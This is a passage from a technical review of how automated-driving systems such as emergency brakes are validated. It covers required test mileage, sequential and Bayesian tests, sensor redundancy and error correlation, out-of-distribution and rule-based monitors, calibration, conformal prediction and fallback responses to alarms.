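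With *A* at one event per million km and *α* = 0.05, the car has to drive 3.0 million km without an event. If the test allows some events, the car has to drive farther, because a car with an event rate above *A* would otherwise be more likely to pass.

| Events allowed | Distance (million km) | How many times better than *A* the car must be to pass half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
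| 2 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.9 |

The last column matters to the manufacturer because a car that exactly meets the accepted failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing, whichever of these tests is used. Wachenfeld and Winner calculate that for a 50% chance of passing the shortest test, a car's failure rate must be about 4.3 times lower than the accepted rate.

The probability that a car that passed is unsafe depends on which cars take the test, so the 5% should not be read as that probability. For example, if only unsafe cars are submitted, every car that passes is unsafe.

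The tester also has to fix the distance in advance. Suppose a car has one event in the first 3.0 million km, and the manufacturer extends the test to 4.7 million km because a test of that length allows one event. With this second chance, a car exactly at the limit has a 7.6% probability of passing instead of 5%.

ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, and its own example uses 67%. At that level, our brake would need only 1.1 million km. Going from 67% to 99% multiplies the distance by about 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6, which would be right for a starting level of 63%.)

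The formula also assumes that the test routes resemble the roads where customers will drive, and that one event does not make another more likely. A car that brakes falsely under one bridge may do so every time it passes. A test route that went under that bridge every day would greatly overestimate the failure rate, and a route that never did would miss the fault.

### From harm to false braking

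Most false braking hurts nobody, so the accepted rate of false braking can be higher than the accepted rate of harm. ISO 21448 relates the two through the same three factors as the ISO 26262 hazard analysis:

*A* = *R*_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

*R*_HB is the accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour HB, here false braking. E means that the situation allows harm, C that nobody manages to control it, and S that the result is severe enough to count. For example, another vehicle might be close behind in 25% of cases, its driver might fail to avoid a collision in 40% of those, and half of the collisions might cause an injury. Then 5% of false braking events would cause an injury. If *A* is now one injury per million km, the accepted rate of false braking is 20 events per million km, and the test distance falls from 3.0 million km to about 150,000 km.

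The reduction in test length depends entirely on the 5% figure. If the true figure were 10%, the test would have to be twice as long. Developers can measure controllability in trials with drivers. *Objektive Bewertung der Kontrollierbarkeit nicht situationsgerechter Reaktionen umfeldsensorbasierter Fahrerassistenzsysteme* (Weitzel, 2013) measured it for unwarranted interventions, dividing situations by brightness, rain, traffic density, type of road and whether the driver was looking away. Such trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if 20 out of 20 drivers avoid a collision, the share who would fail could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

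One of the three objections Putze and colleagues raise is that the formula omits some of the conditions on which the probabilities depend. P(S|C) should be P(S|C, E, HB), because severity depends on what led to the collision. Perhaps 10% of all rear-end collisions injure someone, compared with 50% of those that follow full braking on a motorway. A team that took the 10% figure from national statistics would accept five times as much false braking on motorways as it should.

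Another objection is that the formula allows only one cause for each harm. If drinks cans led to 0.6 injuries per million km and gully covers to another 0.6, each would be within a limit of one injury per million km, but the total of 1.2 would exceed it.

The example in the standard treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they can depend on the system. Putze and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier example of ice sheets on a truck's roof. A car that mostly uses motorways spends more time behind trucks than one that takes country roads, so it is more exposed to falling ice. Each probability therefore needs either its own validation for the system in question or a justification for using a general figure.

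Their corrected version starts from the triggering condition T and adds up all the known ways to reach the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) P(B|T) P(E|B,T) P(H|E,B,T).

B is the hazardous behaviour and E is the hazardous event. The sum runs over every known combination of T, B and E. It is an upper limit because it counts a case twice if two combinations occur together.

The correction fixes the arithmetic, but the sum still omits undiscovered triggers. Counting false braking on the road is better in this respect because it includes events with unknown causes.

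### Why mileage fails for automated driving

Road tests are already expensive for cars with drivers. Wachenfeld and Winner cite up to two million test kilometres for releasing a single driver assistance system, and 36 million for one generation of the Mercedes E-Class. These distances suffice because a human is there to correct mistakes. If a test driver can handle a sample of situations, testers assume that anyone with a driving licence can handle the rest. Without a driver, testers can't make that assumption, and the tests have to show that the technical system is safe on its own.

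Human drivers are the natural benchmark, and they rarely have fatal crashes. Germany had 3,375 fatal crashes in 2012 over 709 billion km, or one every 210 million km. Wachenfeld and Winner calculate that a car twice as safe would have to drive about 2.1 billion km to have an even chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that it is safer than human drivers. Over that distance, it would have about five fatal crashes on average.

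Statistical testing requires more distance on easier roads, where human drivers crash less often. German motorways had one fatal crash per 662 million km driven, so a motorway system would need 6.62 billion test kilometres. Wachenfeld and Winner note that, from a purely statistical point of view, developers should start where humans drive badly.

A shorter test can easily rank the less safe of two cars above the safer one. Over 420 million km, a car at the human average has a 14% chance of having no fatal crash, while a car twice as safe has a 37% chance of having exactly one.

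*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, found that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) restate the calculation for deaths in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the rate is 20% lower would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years for the same fleet.

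Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Large fleets in service can cover the distances needed, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

A draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues point out that deriving the test distance for higher levels the same way as for Level 2 gives an infeasible target. The shorter distance suggested in the draft therefore needs other supporting evidence.

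### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues examined ten approaches to reducing test driving. For each approach, they judged how well the saving can be calculated, what could invalidate the result, what is missing before anyone can use it, and how much the tester must know about the system's internals. They call these ratings subjective.

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
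|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Counts false braking instead of harm | Overlooked dependencies between the factors |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Measures a frequent precursor and the response to it separately | The probabilities may change with the system |
| Redundancy | Gives each independent channel an easier target | The channels may share weaknesses |
| Less certainty | Accepts a higher *α* or a smaller safety factor | May amount to negligence unless well justified |
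| Sequential tests | Lets the tester decide as the data come in | The guarantees depend on how the tester sets up the hypotheses |
| Bayesian methods | Adds earlier knowledge to the test results | No standard way to express that knowledge as a probability |
| High-yield routes | Favours roads where failures are likely | No published calculation of the saving |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Sensitive to how the team measures nearness |
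| Virtual field tests | Replays recorded drives through new software | No validated way to adapt recordings to new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Replaces distance with chosen scenarios | No agreed level of sufficient coverage |

The exposure, controllability and severity calculation above splits the acceptance criterion, and Betschinske and colleagues consider this method close to ready for use. Redundancy is also well described, but it requires full knowledge of the design, and few manufacturers would build two complete independent channels for something as complex as an emergency brake.

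Testing on routes chosen because they produce more failures would require importance sampling to correct for the unusual mix of roads, and this is difficult because describing a real route takes many parameters. A route may also coincide with failures without causing them. Excluding conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off avoids both problems.

Developers commonly replay recorded drives when only the software changes. If a sensor moves or its resolution changes, the recordings no longer match what the new car would have received. In 2021, the supplier ZF announced a method for converting old recordings to new sensors, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of how it works.

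They conclude that no approach is both fully worked out and widely accepted, and that none can fully replace field tests. Even scenario-based testing, which many researchers expect to dominate, relies on field data to check whether the scenarios cover real traffic.

### Splitting the hazardous behaviour

Testers can also shorten a road test by multiplying the rate of a trigger by the probability that the car responds badly to it, as in the earlier example with drinks cans. Betschinske and colleagues describe a version for emergency braking. The software often predicts a collision that is not going to happen, but its decision logic usually prevents the car from braking. These false predictions happen much more often than false braking, so a tester can estimate their rate sooner.

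Suppose a car is allowed to brake falsely at most once per million km, and at most one false prediction in 200 leads to braking. The software can then make up to 200 false predictions per million km, or one every 5,000 km. If it makes one every 10,000 km, it has about a 70% chance of passing a 100,000 km test that allows up to 11 false predictions. A car that brakes falsely more often than allowed would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

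But the tester also has to show that no more than one in 200 false predictions leads to braking. With the other 2.5% of the error allowance, this requires a sample of 736 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one false prediction per 10,000 km, collecting them takes more than 7 million km of driving, over twice the distance of the original test.

Betschinske and colleagues propose collecting the false predictions by running the new software on recordings from older vehicles. The saving is large if the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new car would on the road, but nobody has an established method for showing that they do. If the older sensors produced mostly easy cases, the estimated failure rate would be too low.

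### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the tester look at the results continuously without raising the error rate. The best-known version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two possible rates: the accepted rate *A* and a better rate *r*. After *d* kilometres with *k* events, the data are

(*r*/*A*)^*k* × e^((*A* − *r*)*d*)

times as probable under *r* as under *A*. The car passes when this ratio reaches (1 − *β*)/*α*, and fails when it drops to *β*/(1 − *α*), where *β* is the intended probability of failing a car whose rate is *r*. These limits keep both error rates close to the chosen values.

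With *A* at one event per million km, *r* at one per 4 million km, *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.2, a car without events passes after 3.7 million km, somewhat later than in the fixed test that allows no events. Each event adds 1.8 million km to the distance needed to pass. Two events within the first 1.6 million km end the test as a failure. The advantage over the fixed test is that one unlucky event does not force a restart.

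The tester must choose both failure rates so that neither is higher than the accepted one. Otherwise, the stated error rate no longer limits how often an unacceptable system passes. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a 2024 proposal by Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri that compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one. This comparison needs less driving, but a system somewhat below the required standard can pass more often than the stated error rate suggests.

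### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the car's failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the car meets the requirement, which is what most people want from a test. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the prior.

A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires the same 3.0 million km as before. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, requires only 1.9 million km because it gives more weight to rates near zero, even though there is no new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to base a different one on real knowledge.

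Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs instead of a complete prior, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above the human death rate *p*, where driving without a death reduces it least.

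The odds that the car is unsafe thus start at 1 to 9 and must fall to 1 to 19 for 95% confidence. An unsafe car has a probability of about e^(−*pn*) of driving *n* miles without a death, while a safe one is nearly certain to do so. Solving e^(−*pn*)/9 = 1/19 with *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 69 million miles, a quarter of the usual 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car is safe, the same calculation gives 476 million miles.

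Whatever evidence justifies the 90% has to make up for the missing 206 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That is reasonable for a subsystem that stops the car after a computer failure, but harder to accept for one that has to recognise when the pedestrian detector is wrong, which also needs a model of traffic.

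A strong prior also helps little once deaths have occurred. After 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation.

Salako and Muhammad found that an analysis meant to be conservative can turn out optimistic if the log counts a classifier's errors without separating false positives from false negatives. In one of their cases, regaining 95% confidence after a single error takes about a thousand times more error-free decisions when the analysis distinguishes the two kinds than when it does not. Under weaker assumptions about the classifier, no number of error-free decisions is enough. The log for an emergency brake should therefore at least record whether the car braked unnecessarily or failed to brake.

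They also examined what happens if successive decisions are not independent. In that case, a long error-free run raises confidence at first but eventually lowers it, because even a poor classifier can go a long time without an error while conditions stay easy.

### Extreme value analysis

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and extreme value analysis uses them to estimate the rate of events that have not happened yet. The team chooses a measure of how close the car came to the event, fits a distribution to the most extreme values and extends the curve to the event. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson did this with recorded human driving. Their estimates agreed with crash statistics, and the method needed much less driving distance than an ordinary test.

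In this made-up example, a score of 1 means the emergency brake fired falsely, and lower scores show how close it came to doing so. The table shows how many times the score exceeds each level in 100,000 km according to two curves, which agree at the two lowest levels.

| Score above | Curve with a thin tail | Curve with a slightly thicker tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 |
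| 0.7 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The first curve predicts one false braking in 10 million km, and the second predicts one in 400,000 km. A team with 100,000 km of data has only a few scores above 0.7 to tell the curves apart. Åsljung and colleagues also found that the estimate depends heavily on the chosen measure.

The method assumes that the rare failure is a more extreme form of something common. This is plausible for following distances, since a driver who often gets fairly close will sometimes get very close, but less so for a learned detector. If a network's training data included no overturned trucks, there may be no near misses before the car drives into one.

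Betschinske and colleagues still think this approach and splitting the hazardous behaviour are particularly worth pursuing, because both also show engineers what happens inside the system before it fails.

### When the software or the city changes

A test result applies to one version of the software in one kind of traffic. A test fleet that drives a million kilometres a month and gets new software every month will never complete the 3.0-million-km test with any version. Wachenfeld and Winner note that a change to the system would mean driving the whole distance again. Earlier driving cannot reveal a fault that a new release introduces, such as the one introduced by the Cruise release of January 2023.

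Moving an unchanged car to another city also weakens the evidence, because the failure rate depends on how often the car meets each situation. If the car fails once in 1,000 encounters with trams and the first city has no trams, testing there cannot detect this weakness. The failure rate can also change within one city, because winter has more darkness and wet roads than summer.

Wachenfeld and Winner consider reuse simplest when a function and its use stay the same. A manufacturer can then extend speed, area or level of automation in small steps and test only what is new. This works less well for a learned component, because retraining can change the whole network. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), it is probably infeasible to support a reliability claim with data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component, because nobody can explain how the versions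 differ.

Another argument is that the car is at least as safe with the new version or in the new city as it was before. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much this argument helps if the car has already driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to support the original claim.

| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
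| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of one per cent requires 19 million miles of driving. At 80%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did from the start, because there was a 90% belief that the old version was extremely safe but there is only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse. More driving with the old version does not always help. After a very long perfect record, the most likely way for the new version to be unsafe is that it is worse than the old one, and the old record cannot rule that out.

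*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter mix and 9% of the summer mix, and the paper treats this difference as grounds for 90% confidence that the car does no worse in summer. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer scenarios. Adding those 1,000 to 200 summer scenarios raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the car meets its target, and further winter driving adds almost nothing.

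The old evidence therefore counts for only about an eighth of its full weight. Going from 14% and 9% to "90% confident" is also a judgement, not a calculation. Fewer difficult scenarios make a lower failure rate likely only if the car fails mainly in the scenarios that people consider difficult. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work.

Some developers instead track whether human drivers take over from the system less often with each new version. Zhao and colleagues accept such trends in these takeovers, called disengagements, for planning but not for safety decisions. A year-long fall in the average disengagement rate does not show that the latest release is safe.

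Zhao and colleagues also mention an argument that does not depend on comparing versions of the learned components. If a simple safety subsystem catches most of the dangerous errors, and developers do not change it while they retrain everything else, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant. They call this a first approximation, because retraining also changes which errors the subsystem has to catch.

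## Monitors and redundant sensors that limit failures on the road

Searches and road tests do not find every wrong assumption, so manufacturers also try to limit the damage an error does. They can add a second sensor to detect what another one misses. They can also add a monitor, a program that watches a learned component and slows or stops the car when the component is probably wrong. Neither safeguard helps if it fails at the same time as the part it backs up, which happens more often than simple calculations suggest.

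### Combining channels

A channel is a sensor together with the software that interprets its signals. Suppose each channel misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and reports a phantom in 1 of 1,000 empty scenes. If the channels err independently, the result depends on the rule for braking:

| The car brakes if | Misses per million obstacles | Phantoms per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel detects something | 1,000 | 1,000 |
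| Either of two channels does | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two channels do | 1,999 | 1 |
| At least two of three channels do | 3 | 3 |

With two channels, the designer can make either false alarms or misses very rare, but only by doubling the rate of the other. An emergency brake might act only when both channels detect a hazard, because an attentive driver covers the misses, while a driverless car would have to brake when either channel detects one. A third channel makes both errors rare but requires another sensor.

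*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on this arithmetic. To meet its target of at most one accident in a billion hours from sensing mistakes, it combines several subsystems that use different technologies and are assumed to err almost independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also squares the failure rate of one channel to get the rate for two, but only if the channels are truly independent. It notes that overlapping fields of view do not make channels independent.

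Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, work out what happens otherwise. If each channel misses an object with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.001 and no correlation, both channels miss one object in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, they both miss about one in 10,000. Once one channel has missed an object, the other misses it about one time in ten, so the second channel reduces misses tenfold instead of a thousandfold. If each channel's miss rate fell tenfold and the correlation stayed at 0.1, the joint miss rate would also fall about tenfold, instead of the hundredfold expected without correlation.

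*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) models three identical sensors that decide by majority vote. For stronger correlations, it uses a beta-binomial distribution, in which the sensors share an error probability that varies at random, as it might with gusts of rain. If each sensor makes a dangerous error once in 10 million hours, a correlation of 0.00001 multiplies the system's error rate by about 7 million compared with independent sensors.

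The system still errs about 30,000 times less often than a single sensor. At a correlation of 0.1, however, the same model gives an error rate about a quarter of a single sensor's, which is a small improvement for two extra sensors. Testing each sensor takes 40 hours of driving if the sensors are independent and 19 million hours if they are fully dependent. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, with two channels, proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

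Majority voting is a simplification, and Berk and colleagues expect modern fusion software to outperform it. They also exclude sensors that do different jobs. A camera that classifies objects and a radar that locates them complement each other, but neither can replace the other. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

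Some faults also bypass redundancy. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed video frames, which corrupt the data before the software combines the sensors' readings. It also describes calibration errors, which shift everything a sensor reports while the sensor still appears to work normally.

### How often channels fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between neural networks that classify small images of letters or objects. Two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, but using a different architecture made hardly any difference. Five separately trained networks were all wrong on about 4% of the letters. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on fewer than one in 100,000 letters.

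The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident, so a monitor that detects low confidence or disagreement would be least useful there. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to make different mistakes. This lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Giving five networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25.

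Letters and digits are very different from traffic. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same 187,544 objects from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving data. The last two columns of the table are derived from their counts.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
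|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are so high in part because they include partly hidden objects, are based on single frames and count a badly placed box as a miss. A car that tracks objects over time would miss fewer. The correlations are more informative than the miss rates. Even within 10 metres, where both sensors work best, the correlation is above the 0.1 in the example. If two channels each missed 1 object in 1,000, a correlation of 0.16 would make joint misses about 160 times as frequent as independence predicts. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay the same in much better detectors, because the errors that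 remain might or might not be mostly shared.

The share of objects that both detectors missed also varied by type, from 23% of cars to 37% of pedestrians and 46% of bicycles. Exactly one of the two detectors found about a third of the pedestrians and bicycles, compared with a quarter of the cars, so a second sensor helps more often with pedestrians and cyclists. But even with both sensors, the car misses pedestrians and cyclists, who have the least protection, more often than it misses other cars.

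Labelling every object by hand is expensive, so Berk and others tried to infer each sensor's reliability from how the sensors agree and disagree. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) checked the method against labelled data from five sensors and found that its estimates had the right order of magnitude. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reported close estimates on Waymo's public data, but the results changed with the chosen parameters. The method cannot learn from the most important case, an object that every sensor misses, because the sensors don't disagree about it.

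### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is designed to recognise inputs that are unlike the training data. It computes an anomaly score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using only data from ordinary driving, for example so that 1% of normal frames raise an alarm. At ten frames a second, that is 360 alarms an hour. Data from ordinary driving cannot show how many strange inputs the monitor misses. To estimate that, engineers need a sample of strange inputs, and the next one on the road may not resemble the sample.

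Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, showed how much the sample matters. They trained four networks to sort small photos into ten classes and added three kinds of monitor. The simplest scores each image as one minus the network's highest class probability. ODIN first alters the image slightly, which affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. OpenMax compares the network's response with its responses to the training images. For each combination of network and monitor, they chose the threshold that rejected 95% of the unfamiliar images and counted how many familiar ones it also rejected.

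| Strange images | Normal images rejected, best combination | Normal images rejected, worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of other things | 46% | 72% |
| House numbers | 10% | 67% |
| Random noise | 0.5% | 99.8% |

One of the networks responded more strongly to noise than to its own training images, so the monitors classified the noise as normal input, even though one would expect noise to be the easiest to recognise. The result for other photos slightly understates the monitors' performance, because some of those photos showed classes the networks had learned. The monitor's AUROC could also differ by up to 20 points between versions of a network whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

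Those experiments used small photos and older networks, but 2026 results on driving data are not much more reassuring. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes. The monitor uses summaries of the detector's internal signals over several frames to predict missed road users, rather than looking for strange inputs as such. It predicts whether the detector is missing at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one in about 15% of the test frames.

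| Failing frames caught | Good frames that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, the monitor raises an alarm in more than half of all frames, and only about 22% of those alarms are justified. It still did better than the alternatives. When set to catch 95% of the failing frames, a score based on distance to the training data also flagged 87% of the good ones. The detector's own confidence flagged 96%, slightly worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because failing frames contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest confidence in the frame. They present their monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

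An OOD monitor is limited because it detects unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones the model gets wrong. The filter in SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, discarded thousands of correct detections of a construction worker, presumably because he looked unfamiliar. Conversely, a drinks can whose echoes match a car's will pass every monitor that receives only those echoes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore treats OOD detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensor data, the context, the flow of data and the model's response time.

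Prediction software offers a better signal, because a car that predicts where another vehicle will be in a second can check the prediction a second later. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) looks for a lasting change in the prediction errors and evaluates monitors by their false alarms and delay. The better signal comes with this delay, and at 50 km/h a car travels another 14 metres if the monitor takes one second to react.

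### Monitors that check rules

A monitor can also check whether a detector's output obeys rules written by engineers. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, required the detector's confidence score for any pedestrian within 30 metres to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They tested the monitor on a camera detector in the CARLA simulator. In 100 ordinary drives, it raised no false alarms. In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian vanished from the output for 12 frames.

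This result is hardly comparable with the much worse ones on nuScenes. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checked, which partly guaranteed a high detection rate. The samples are also small. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, so at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 19%. The false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per drive.

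The monitor missed two of the 31 failures because the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule forbade that. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must not be classified as a statue. The monitor could check this rule in a simulator, where the true identity of each object is available, but not on the road, where it would first need to establish that the supposed statue is a pedestrian.

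### Confidence scores that mean something

A network's scores would be much more useful if one could read them as probabilities. In a calibrated network, about 90% of detections scored 0.9 are correct. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) note in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that neural networks tend to be overconfident, and describe several remedies.

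The simplest way to adjust a network's confidence scores is temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With raw outputs of 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background", the usual formula gives e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 98% for "pedestrian". Dividing both outputs by 2 gives 88%. Engineers choose the constant that makes the scores fit labelled data. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the network makes as many mistakes as before, but with lower confidence scores.

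Calibration holds on average over data like those used to fit it. Suppose 80% of detections with a score of 0.9 occur by day, when 95% are right, and the rest occur at night, when 70% are right. Overall, 90% are right, so the network is calibrated at that score, but its error rate at night is 30%, three times what the score implies.

Other methods run several networks, or run one network many times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the outputs differ. This can require too much computation to be practical. Mohseni and colleagues cite a steering network that needed 128 runs for one estimate.

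Kläs and colleagues proposed the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates a network's error rate from the driving conditions without changing the network. A decision tree groups labelled test data by factors such as rain, light and distance, and the wrapper stores an upper confidence limit on the error rate for each group. If the network made 2 errors in 5,000 images in clear daylight and 40 in 1,000 on rainy nights, the limits at 95% confidence would be about 0.13% and 5%. On the road, the wrapper looks up the limit for the current group. It separately estimates the probability that the car is outside the conditions the network was designed for.

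This solves the day and night problem, and people can read the tree. But the car has to measure the factors reliably while driving, and the limits hold only if the test images in each group resemble what the car encounters in those conditions. The tree also doesn't account for factors that nobody included, such as work clothes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming anything about the network. Suppose engineers have 999 recorded cases in which a network predicted where a pedestrian would be one second later. They sort the errors by size, and the 950th smallest is 0.8 metres. On the road, the car draws a circle of radius 0.8 metres around each prediction. The circle contains the pedestrian's actual position with at least 95% probability.

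If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. In general, with *n* recorded cases and an accepted error probability *α*, the engineers take the error at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For *α* = 1 in 10,000, they need at least 9,999 cases. A smaller *α* also makes the circle larger, and a car that allows for very large circles will wait for pedestrians who are far from its path.

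A new case is "like the old ones" if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new cases together would not change their joint probabilities. Driving breaks this assumption in several ways. The recordings may come from summer and the new case from winter. Consecutive frames show the same pedestrian, so 999 frames may amount to only a few independent cases. Abrecht and colleagues add that sensors age. Pedestrians also react to the car, so a new planner changes how they move.

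Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in twenty is a child, the circles could contain 96% of adults and only 76% of children and still satisfy the guarantee. Engineers can compute separate circles for each group, but the car then has to identify each pedestrian's group.

### What the car does about an alarm

A safety envelope acts without waiting for an alarm. It is a set of fixed rules that override the planner whenever it proposes something dangerous. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* introduced the best-known example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

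*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* is the car's speed, *w* the speed of the car ahead, *t* the response time, *a* the car's maximum acceleration before it responds, *b* the braking it can count on, and *B* the hardest braking of the car ahead. If both cars travel at 72 km/h, with *t* = 0.5 s and *a*, *b* and *B* equal to 2, 6 and 8 m/s², the gap is 22 metres. If a wet road reduces *b* to 4 m/s², the gap is 40 metres.

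The paper proves that a car obeying its rules never causes an accident through its own fault. The proof covers the car's decisions and assumes that it perceives the scene correctly. A car that does not detect the vehicle ahead will not keep a safe gap, and one that assumes dry asphalt on ice will leave too short a gap. The envelope therefore protects well against errors in a learned planner but very little against errors in a learned detector. It also slows the car in dense traffic, where other drivers move into a 22-metre gap and the car has to fall back again.

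After an alarm, the car has several options, all with a price:

| Response | What it requires | When it is dangerous | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Very little | Fast traffic behind | Travel time |
| Stop | A safe place and enough perception to reach it | In a live lane, a tunnel or on a level crossing | The trip, and perhaps a blocked road |
| Hand over | A driver who is ready, and several seconds | When the driver is distracted or the warning comes late | The driver's free time |
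| Switch to a backup | A second system that can drive | When both share the fault | Extra hardware |
| Narrow the ODD | A reliable way to recognise its limits | When conditions change during a trip | Roads, hours or weather |

Stopping after a failure is probably the right choice for a delivery robot on a pavement, but it can be dangerous on a motorway. A driver approaching at 130 km/h needs about 130 metres to react and stop. If fog or a bend limits the view to 100 metres, the driver can't brake in time to avoid a stationary car. Moving to the roadside requires perception, which may be what has failed. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

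Handing control to the driver works for problems that develop slowly, such as approaching rain. It does not help when the detector has just missed a pedestrian, because if the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 130 km/h travels 360 metres first.

Narrowing the ODD avoids the alarm, as when Conrad and Schildbach excluded temperatures below 4 °C for their motorway planner. If it rains 10% of the time, a service that excludes rain loses at least 10% of its hours, and more if it also cancels trips when rain is only likely. The car must also recognise the limit of its ODD, and the restriction can fail if a component mistakes another road for a motorway, as in the Qualcomm example.

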